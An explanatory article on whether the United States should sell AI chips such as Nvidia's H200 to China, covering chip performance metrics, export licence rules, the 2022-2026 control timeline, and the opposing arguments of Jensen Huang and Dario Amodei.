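# Market-first and risk-control arguments in AI policy: whether to keep selling when a rival cannot be stopped

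## AI chips, export controls and the question of whether to sell

Market-first and risk-control arguments are opposing positions in AI policy on whether a country should keep selling a technology to a rival that will develop it anyway. The market-first argument is that the rival will advance regardless, so the country should keep selling or investing and take the returns. The risk-control argument is that even if nobody can stop the rival, a government can still limit what the rival gets, how much and when, and that the danger justifies the limits.

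A country may make something that a rival wants while the rival builds its own version, which for now is worse and in short supply. If the country sells, it earns money and the rival gets the goods sooner. If it refuses, it loses that money and gives the rival another reason to finish its own version. The main dispute of this kind today is over the sale of American AI chips to China, especially those made by Nvidia, which dominates the market. Much of the dispute depends on technical and legal details of that trade.

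### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for computer games. An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and using it means repeatedly multiplying them with other numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that GPUs became the standard hardware for AI because they do many of these multiplications at once.

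Training builds a model from data. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts the parameters and repeats this until the predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a question or write a program. Processor speed usually limits training, while memory speed more often limits inference, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each new token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Nvidia lists the H200, the chip at the centre of the recent dispute, with 141 gigabytes of memory and a reading speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. One H200 needs about 15 milliseconds to read them, so in ordinary operation it gives a single user at most about 70 tokens a second, however fast its processor is.

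Only high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reaches such speeds. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another right beside the processor, to deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The H200 has six of these stacks.

Companies train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time, by connecting tens of thousands of chips into one system. xAI's Colossus data centre held 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and 30,000 newer ones in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. A buyer can therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them. IFP estimated that a Chinese developer using H200s could match an American training system built from Nvidia's best chips of 2025 at roughly 50 percent extra cost. A country's total stock of chips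 (its computing power, or "compute") also determines how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model can work at the same time. A rule that restricts only the newest chip does not limit how much computing power a buyer can assemble from older ones.

### How US rules measure a chip

The US government needs a number that says which chips are powerful enough to control. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

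TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply–accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply–accumulate operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers normally count the two separately, so their published speeds already include this factor. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation ignores speed gains from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros.

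Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the number of bits, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. That is about 15% of the H200's TPP and just under 2,400, one of the thresholds at which export controls begin.

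Total processing performance (TPP) can be misleading when used to compare chips from different generations. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's B300, its top chip of 2025, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip it could then sell to China, and that approval of the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. But the B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 cannot, and the B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed. IFP noted in December 2025 that developers were not yet benefiting from that speed in training. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the H200.

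### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Most of the high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC makes the H200 on what it calls a 4nm process. Such labels, or "nodes", name generations of manufacturing: 7nm, then 5nm and 4nm, then 3nm and 2nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a lower number still means smaller transistors, so more fit in the same area and each calculation uses less electricity.

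Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The Dutch government blocks their export to China. In principle, that should rule out Chinese production at 3nm and 2nm, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, can reach 7nm if the manufacturer exposes the same layer several times, but this adds steps and produces more faulty chips. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, uses this method to make the Ascend chips that Huawei designs. The best of them in late 2025, the Ascend 910C, had about three quarters of the H200's processing power.

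### How an export licence works

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. According to the National Law Review, applicants usually describe the item and its quantity, name the buyers and their owners, and explain what the buyers will use it for.

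*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations sets the timetable for licence applications. Within nine days, the bureau approves the application, announces that it intends to refuse it, returns it if the exporter needs no licence, or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and is treated as having no objection if it doesn't reply. If the departments disagree, the case goes through up to three committees, and a department that still objects can appeal to the President. The limit for the whole process is 90 days, though some steps, such as checks on the buyer, don't count towards it. A licence can carry conditions, and the government can revoke it without notice.

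Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an export license application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits. The government can open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

US export controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign factory may need a US licence for products it makes with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security used this rule to cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

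### The controls since 2022

Since 2022 Washington has tightened the rules, loosened some of them and tightened others again.

- 7 October 2022: The Commerce Department issued its first controls on AI chips for China, together with controls on chipmaking equipment. They covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions.
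- 2022 to 2023: Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, nearly identical chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the government banned those too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.
- 2 December 2024: The controls expanded to high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes.
- April to August 2025: The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 and at first refused one. Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang had met President Trump, the company announced that the government would grant licences after all. In August the government said it would take 15 percent of the sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
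- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions.
- 16 November 2026: The bureau filed a rule on remote access, the practice of renting chips in a data centre elsewhere instead of owning them. It requires licences for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.
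- 17 November 2026: Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200-class chips to China. Kress gave no reason, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200 itself.

### The market-first argument, premise by premise

Huang was the best-known advocate of selling. In April 2026, he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives a fuller version of the argument. The argument runs as follows, including the steps its supporters often leave unstated.

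1. China will go on developing AI, and its own AI chips, whatever the United States refuses to sell.
2. A shortage of American chips hands Huawei and other Chinese makers customers, revenue and a reason to invest, so a refusal to sell speeds up their progress.
3. Chinese companies that can buy American chips will keep building on American hardware and software, and the cost of switching will hold them there (an effect that economists call lock-in).
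4. Revenue from the sales helps to pay for the next generation of American chips.
5. Leadership in AI belongs to the country whose technology the rest of the world builds on.
6. The chips sold do not add enough danger to outweigh these gains.

Therefore the United States should keep selling AI chips to China and take the returns.

The Brookings commentary relies mainly on premises 2 and 5. It notes that Huawei already has a presence across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa through its phones, cars and factory equipment. If Huawei's data-centre chips caught up with American ones, the commentary argues, buyers there would have good reason to get the whole system from one supplier. Its conclusion is narrower than the one above because it would withhold the most capable chips. The US government has used similar reasoning. When the H200 rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export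 controls, predicted in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

A more modest version of the argument drops premise 2 and holds only that refusing to sell costs the seller money without affecting China's progress. The Brookings version is bolder, since it holds that refusing to sell helps China.

### Four claims to keep apart

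"They will do it anyway" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The claim that China cannot be stopped means that it will eventually have advanced chips and models of its own, but does not specify when. Someone can accept the claim and still think that export controls will delay China by five years. The Congressional Research Service describes the aim of the American controls as slowing China's development of competitive capabilities while keeping the American lead, which does not require stopping China for good.

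The claim that a rival cannot be slowed is much stronger than the claim that it cannot be stopped. It would mean that China reaches each level of capability at about the same time with or without American chips. This could happen if China made more of its own chips or made better use of a small supply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, using programming techniques that made up for the chips' slower connections.

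Another claim is that the rival will replace whatever the seller withholds. The substitution rate measures this as the share of the withheld supply that the buyer replaces from other sources within a stated time. If the United States withholds a million chips, and within two years China obtains the equivalent of 300,000 that it would not otherwise have had, the rate is 30 percent over two years. Chips that Huawei would have made anyway do not count, because China would have had those on top of the American ones. A rate of 30 percent after two years might reach 100 percent after eight, in which case China would have replaced everything but still lost time. The backfire argument in Brookings amounts to a prediction that the rate eventually passes 100 percent. US export law has a related test called foreign availability, which is whether buyers can get a controlled item abroad in enough quantity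 and quality to defeat the control.

The last claim is that selling chips to the rival does not make it more dangerous. This more or less follows if China would quickly replace every chip it was denied, since the sale would then change only who gets paid. But people also defend the claim on grounds that could hold even if China replaced none of the chips, for instance that Chinese companies would use the extra chips for ordinary commerce, or that the danger depends on how developers build and test their models and hardly at all on how many chips they own. A rival that nobody can stop may still become more dangerous with each shipment, if the chips let it train a stronger model a year earlier or run ten times as many copies of the one it has.

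## The case for staying in the market

Huang gave his longest defense of chip sales to China in April 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Jensen Huang*. Patel said he had no settled view and would argue the opposite side, and they spent 37 minutes on China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that November, returned 11 days later at President Trump's request, and made the same case to Congress at the start of December.

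Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, stands to gain from the chip sales to China that he recommends. In 2025 he complained to investors that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed" to American industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). But officials and analysts who don't sell chips have argued much the same, so the case deserves an answer on its merits.

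### What Huang would sell

Huang argues that Nvidia should compete in every market, including China, but give American developers its newest chips first, and more of them than anyone else. He told Patel that nobody was advocating "all or nothing". Nvidia also invests in American labs that cannot afford to buy its chips.

In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) reduced this case to three principles. The world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. America should have the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. The United States should support open models, which anyone can download and modify. In a statement to House members two days earlier, Huang also accepted that national security puts some limits on sales.

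Officials in the Trump administration made a similar distinction in July 2025, when Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed selling China the best American chips but called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had settled on roughly the "fourth best" chip (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025).

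Huang's principle of "first" and "more" doesn't specify how large the American lead should be. Huang told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, while Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the American amount. Both ratios satisfy the principle, as would two to one. Someone who accepts it still has to decide how many chips to sell and how far behind the best chips they should be.

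The position is also less friendly to China than its critics in Washington sometimes suggest. In *黄仁勋“5页声明”，炸出了美国“猪队友”* (2026), a commentary on the House statement, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* said that Huang and the hawks who want to end sales to China have broadly the same goal. It said Huang wants American technology to be the global standard so that Washington can decide who gets the most advanced products.

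### Chips, electricity and researchers

Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American AI developer Anthropic had just announced. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic kept it from the public while software makers repaired them. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese developers had enough chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

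Huang replied that China already had enough hardware. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount, and that China had plenty of the same kind. He added that China makes about 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips, employs about half of the world's AI researchers and has more electricity than it can use, with whole data centres empty but fully powered.

Plentiful electricity can partly make up for worse chips. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, which is valuable in the United States, where power is scarce. A country with power to spare can run a larger number of older chips. When Patel pointed out that Huawei's Ascend 910C had only a third to a half of the H200's performance, Huang answered that Chinese companies "use twice as many". He considered China's 7nm chips essentially equal to Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H200, and said developers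 had trained most of today's models on Hopper.

Researchers can also make up for missing hardware with better algorithms. Huang estimated that better transistors improve computing by about 25 percent a year, while better algorithms can bring a tenfold gain. One of his examples was the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token and so needs less calculation. Researchers who are short of chips have the strongest reason to look for such improvements, and he thought Chinese researchers had found many of them.

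This argument depends on a threshold. If China already has enough computing power to make a dangerous model possible, further chips don't create the danger. Patel rejected the threshold, arguing that every additional chip adds to the danger because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, even if the same model runs all of them. Huang responded by asking Patel to acknowledge that every additional sale benefits American industry. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the additional chips are harmless.

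The point about electricity also weakens Huang's case. As Patel noted, empty data centres with power still need chips, so spare electricity makes each imported chip more useful to China. Huang also argued that China could progress without the newest factories, because Blackwell was up to 50 times as efficient as Hopper, the generation before it, mostly through better design and software. But if one generation can improve efficiency that much, a country whose chips roughly match Hopper is a long way behind.

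How many chips Huawei can make is a factual question. Huang put its shipments in the millions, while Patel doubted that Chinese factories could produce enough processors and memory to close the gap.

### Whose hardware the developers use

Huang's hopes depend mostly on developers. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, and they prefer to write for a platform that many people already have. Nvidia has several hundred million GPUs in use. Each developer who joins adds tools and finds bugs, which makes the platform more attractive to other developers.

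Huang argues that selling to China also affects which chips other countries buy. Chinese developers publish more open models than anyone else. Those models will run best on the chips they are built on, so a company in India or the Middle East that downloads one has a reason to buy the same chips, whether from Nvidia or Huawei. Huang therefore called the day when DeepSeek releases a model on Huawei's chips first "a horrible outcome for our nation".

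Patel objected that models are not tied to one kind of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium processors. Huang replied that moving a model takes a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries will choose what works best out of the box. Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without preventing Chinese rivals from taking over much of the market. Huang answered that drivers can easily switch makes of car, but that computing platforms such as x86 and ARM, the two main families of processor design, have kept their users for decades. Both were arguing from general experience here, and neither offered evidence of what Chinese developers do when they have a choice.

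Lutnick made a blunter version of the argument on television in July 2025. According to Rabello, he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software that AI runs on. According to Briefly's *Howard Lutnick says he's fine with Nvidia selling its 'fourth best' AI chips*, he reasoned that the Chinese can build their own chips, so the United States should keep them buying by staying one step ahead of what they can build.

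Lutnick's rule is that the chips for sale must always be slightly better than China's own. Although he didn't say so, this means their quality has to rise whenever Huawei improves, and the rule sets no fixed point at which the danger would be a reason to stop selling.

The remark also insulted Chinese leaders, and officials soon told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders after U.S. Official's 'Addiction' Remark*, which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. China had already been trying to replace foreign chips for years, but hearing that the U.S. wanted it to be dependent gave it another good reason to do so.

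ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast discussion of the H20 decision, asked how dependent China would let itself become under Lutnick's plan and whether the United States could ever use that dependence. Using it would mean threatening to cut off supplies. Each threat would give China more reason not to depend on those supplies, so Washington may be able to use the leverage only once or twice.

### Taking customers from Huawei

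A chip company has to pay for design and software before it sells anything, and selling more chips spreads those costs. Sales also bring in users, whose complaints help improve the product. An American ban gives Huawei the whole Chinese market in which to spread its costs and improve its chips. Brookings made this argument when it predicted that scarcity would push up Chinese investment.

Sacks thought that this was just what Beijing wanted. The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China* quotes his view that China would like Huawei to dominate at home and then use that position to dominate the world market, so that Huawei itself would welcome a ban on all American chips in China. Sacks would still have withheld the "latest and greatest". He also worried about strict limits on sales to friendly countries, and warned that Americans might one day find that "Huawei is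 everywhere", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up to the U.S.*

The disagreement with Anthropic is sharpest over chip sales to China. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported the opposing arguments of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Amodei argued that selling chips to China defeats the purpose of winning market share for American technology, because even older chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan argued that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its technical progress. Both may be right, in which case a government that allows the sales would be accepting stronger Chinese models now in order to slow China's progress on chips.

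Huang told Patel that the ban had backfired, citing Huawei's record year and the several other Chinese chip companies that had just gone public. He also said in an interview that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*). Chinese chipmakers did grow during the controls, but these facts don't show how much of the growth the controls caused, because Beijing was supporting those companies anyway and demand for AI chips was rising everywhere.

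American sales can hurt Huawei only if two further conditions hold. The first is that Huawei is short of customers. If its factories limit its sales instead, it will sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and American chips will only add to China's supply. The second is that Beijing lets Chinese companies buy American chips. In September 2025, after Beijing had ordered companies to stop buying certain Nvidia processors, Sacks wrote that "China is not desperate for our chips", in a post that Webull quoted. He took this as a reason to loosen American rules, but looser rules cannot take customers from Huawei while Beijing is telling those customers to stay with it.

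More recent evidence gives some support to both sides. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that under the new American rules of November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, while China pushed harder for self-reliance. The restrictions seem to be slowing Chinese companies but also giving them stronger reasons to buy Chinese.

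### Profits, suppliers and the five layers

Supporters of sales often add that the profits pay for the next generation of American chips. Huang makes a less direct argument, that suppliers such as TSMC and memory makers build new factories because they trust Nvidia to sell what those factories produce. Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments to such suppliers at almost $100 billion. Huang says the suppliers' trust depends on the size of the demand for Nvidia's products, and that China is the world's second-largest computing market.

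This may be the weakest part of the case, at least in the near term. Huang told Patel that demand already exceeded supply, and a company that can sell everything it makes doesn't need another market to keep its suppliers busy. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's forecasts assumed no sales in China and that any would be "a bonus". The argument gets stronger over a longer period, if demand elsewhere falls or if Huawei uses the Chinese market to build a supplier network like Nvidia's.

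Huang also objects to who bears the losses from export controls. He describes AI as a "five-layer cake" that has energy at the bottom and also includes chips, models, and applications, the layer he considers most important. He thinks the United States should try to win in all five. He asked Patel why one layer should lose an entire market to benefit another, and complained that the policy served "one company", apparently meaning Anthropic.

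Controls do put most of their direct cost on chipmakers, and American model developers gain from weaker competitors. Both points should matter to anyone who sees the race purely as a contest for market share. But Patel singled out the models because he thought they could do serious harm, and a policy meant to prevent harm cannot weigh every layer equally if the harm comes mainly from one of them.

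### Trade and dialogue

When Patel asked about cyberattacks, Huang first proposed talking to China. He said that treating the country as an enemy was unlikely to make anyone safer. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to be in contact, and he thought the two governments should try to agree on what not to use AI for. He added that the people who protect computer systems need open models, many of which come from China, and that he didn't want American policy to stifle that work.

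Huang did not explain why any of this requires selling chips. The United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviets. Talks between researchers depend more on visas and willing governments than on chip sales.

Sacks linked trade to cooperation more concretely. China had recently restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many advanced products require. He argued that as long as the United States needs such things from China, it will have to offer something in return. Chips are an obvious candidate. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, mentioned that China may also be less likely to attack Taiwan while it depends on chips that TSMC makes there. Both arguments give Washington a reason to sell even if the chips make Chinese AI stronger. But both depend on China valuing the chips highly, which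 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can do just as well without them.

Huang's reassurances about how China uses the chips have become somewhat less convincing. He used to say confidently that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips into China and that the country was not using American chips to train its weapons. When House members questioned him for almost 12 hours on 1 December, he mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

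### Can both claims be true?

Late in the discussion, Patel said that Huang seemed to be claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were so much better and that China would do exactly the same things without Nvidia. Patel asked how both claims could be true.

A Chinese company may prefer Nvidia's chips but still buy Huawei's if it cannot get Nvidia's. Huang thought this was obvious: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

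This answers part of the challenge well. Buyers can prefer Nvidia's chips and still make do with Huawei's, which explains why Huawei can have a record year with worse chips and why Nvidia could expect to win customers back. But the answer leaves open whether buyers can do the same work, at the same time, with Huawei's chips.

That depends on how many chips Huawei can deliver. Suppose a Chinese developer wants the computing power of 100,000 H200s and, by Huang's rule, two Huawei chips replace one of Nvidia's. If Huawei can deliver 200,000 chips, the developer pays more and has a harder time with the software, but gets the computing power it wanted. If Huawei can deliver only 120,000, the developer gets the equivalent of 60,000 H200s and has to train a smaller model or wait longer for a large one. Both of Huang's claims hold in either case, because the developer prefers Nvidia but takes the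 only choice it has.

Patel pressed the point, saying that the chips were better because they provided more computing power, which meant better models. Huang first denied this and said they were better because they were easier to program. Then he said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He argued that having developers everywhere on its technology was worth more to the United States.

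That changed Huang's argument. If the sales do give China computing power it would otherwise lack, he can no longer show they are harmless by saying "they will do it anyway", and has to show that the gains outweigh the harm. When Patel asked him directly whether he accepted that selling could do harm, Huang answered by describing the harm of not selling.

The two claims could both hold at different times, since Nvidia's chips are better now and China will catch up eventually. Huang has varied on how close China is. Congressional testimony against the sales (FDD, 2026) quoted his remark to the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", which he soon revised to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". But if China will catch up only later, the sales matter most in the next few years, which were the years that worried Patel. Huang replied that if these years were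 critical, it was all the more important for the world's models to run on American technology. Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese model from attacking American software, and Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way".

The case also depends on American chips being clearly better than Huawei's, so that Chinese developers stay on American technology, while adding little to what China can do without them, so that selling them is harmless. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, Huang endorsed an interviewer's summary that if America blocks all sales, "China does it anyway". If China literally had all the chips it needed, few Chinese companies would have much reason to buy Nvidia's. Both conditions can hold only if Chinese companies want American chips mainly for convenience, such as familiar software and fewer faults, and if China can get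 enough of its own chips for the most demanding work.

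## The case for restricting sales

Supporters of export controls expect China to be short of advanced chips for several more years, whatever Huawei achieves. The controls' best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers they hold back. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong controls in a Wall Street Journal opinion article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reported that by September 2026 he wanted Washington to block all sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Other defenders of the controls include the policy analysts Chris McGuire, Gregory Allen and Lennart Heim, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman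 of the House committee on competition with China.

Supporters of restrictions argue that computing power is the one input to AI in which the United States has a large lead. More of it would let China build better models sooner and run more copies of them. Each shipment adds to China's computing power, so further sales do harm however many chips it already has. Supporters consider a delay worthwhile even if China eventually develops those models anyway. They also argue that Nvidia's profits are not enough to justify the sales, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

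### The one input in short supply

China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. That leaves computing power as the only basis for the American lead. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. He said China also keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 percent more.

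Huang cites the same strengths as evidence that China can manage without American chips. McGuire and Chhabra conclude from them that chips are the one thing holding China back. The two sides disagree about whether the other inputs can replace chips or only make them more useful.

Chips are also easier to control than the other inputs. A government can't recall a published algorithm, but only a few factories make the best chips, and large shipments are hard to hide. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

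Huang expects a shortage of chips to produce better algorithms, but Amodei thinks better algorithms make chips more valuable. If a new method halves the cost of training a $10 million model, a developer with $10 million will usually still spend it all and get a better model. American developers can adopt the method too. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the rivalry with China, argues that finding such methods also takes many experiments, which need chips.

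Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates this account. It gives a Chinese developer some of the benefit of American computing power without the chips. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale and wants Congress to make clear that it is illegal. As long as distillation continues, chip controls will delay Chinese developers less than the difference in chips suggests.

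### Why each additional chip counts

Patel argued that "any marginal compute is helpful", disputing Huang's claim that China had already passed the threshold of danger. Extra chips help in three ways, and not all of these benefits grow at the same rate.

The first is that more computing power trains a better model. Amodei illustrates this with made-up figures in which a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points, so each doubling adds about 6 (20 × log₁₀ 2). On this curve, more computing power always helps, but the same shipment of chips adds less to a country that already has many than to one that has few.

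Extra chips also bring a given model sooner. Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching any given level of ability about fourfold each year. Suppose China uses the same methods as the United States but has less computing power, and its stock of chips stays the same. It then has to wait for the cost to fall far enough:

delay in years = log(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power) ÷ log(4)

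If the United States has four times China's computing power, the delay is one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American lead at roughly ten times, which would make the delay about 20 months. Selling China enough chips to double its computing power would shorten either delay by six months. These estimates are rough because they assume that both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest model. Chinese models have followed American ones more closely than estimated, which Anthropic attributes to smuggling, rented chips and distillation.

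The number of copies of an AI model a country can run rises in direct proportion to the number of chips it has. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei imagines a country with 100 million genius-level AI workers that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the computing power would have 10 million, enough for only one of those jobs.

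If there is no threshold below which chip sales are safe, every chip adds some danger, but that could justify a low limit on sales as easily as a ban. Huang objected that the same logic would cover ordinary processors, memory chips and even electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory. But it sells China plenty of ordinary memory, which must also help Chinese AI a little. A sensible policy would weigh how much danger each sale adds against what the seller gets in return.

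Amodei himself used a threshold in the same January 2025 essay. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, and he doubted that the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. On that view, a sale of 50,000 chips hardly matters compared with one that takes China past the millions it would need. The H200 dispute involved quantities on the larger scale, since McGuire considered exports of three million chips in 2026 alone.

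### What a delay is worth

A delay is most valuable if it covers the critical period for building extremely powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that this period would very likely fall within those years. In his June essay, he compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

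Amodei gives two main reasons why a temporary lead might have lasting effects. AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so the leader may be able to pull further ahead. He also thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend against hostile AI, so the defenders need to have it first. As a small example, Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month with early access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Those fixes will remain in place after the rival catches up.

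This reasoning depends heavily on timing. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, disputes seven assumptions, the first of which is that the next two years will decide the competition. Amodei's dates for the critical period have varied. In January 2025 he wrote about 2026 and 2027, Anthropic's paper of May 2026 was about 2028, and in September 2026 he called the next three to five years the most important. AI has advanced very quickly in the meantime, so the later dates don't show that he was wrong about where it is going. But the longer the critical period lasts, the longer the controls have to hold and the more time Chinese chipmakers have to catch up.

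It is also unclear how much power a lead in models would bring. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when factories, minerals and alliances also count. In his testimony, Chhabra put China's manufacturing and defense industries at more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times. He worried that China could put powerful AI to work in all those factories, which makes it more dangerous for China to draw level in AI. But the same figures also suggest that an American lead of a year or two would be worth less than the comparison with swordsmen implies.

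### Profits and who bears the harm

Chip sales can impose costs on people outside the transaction, which economists call externalities. Suppose a shipment earns Nvidia $5 billion but raises the chance of a $1 trillion cyberattack by one percentage point. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the sale is bad for the world, but almost none of that damage appears in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia may therefore be the wrong judge of whether the sale should go ahead, even if it honestly believes in it.

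The 25 percent share of H200 sales revenue that the US government negotiated doesn't correct this, because it rises with the price of the chips, and a tax on a harmful product should rise with the harm. The share also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

The profits still count as a benefit, since they go to American shareholders and workers and provide tax revenue. If the shipment raised the chance of the attack by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected damage would be $1 billion and the sale might well be worth making. Nobody knows how much it would actually raise the risk. The externality is a good reason for the government to make the decision instead of Nvidia, but it isn't enough to determine whether the sale should go ahead.

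### The comparison with uranium

Amodei often compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", he said in Davos in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In his essay that month, he wrote that American talk of "winning" through such sales was like boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy" when Patel repeated it to him.

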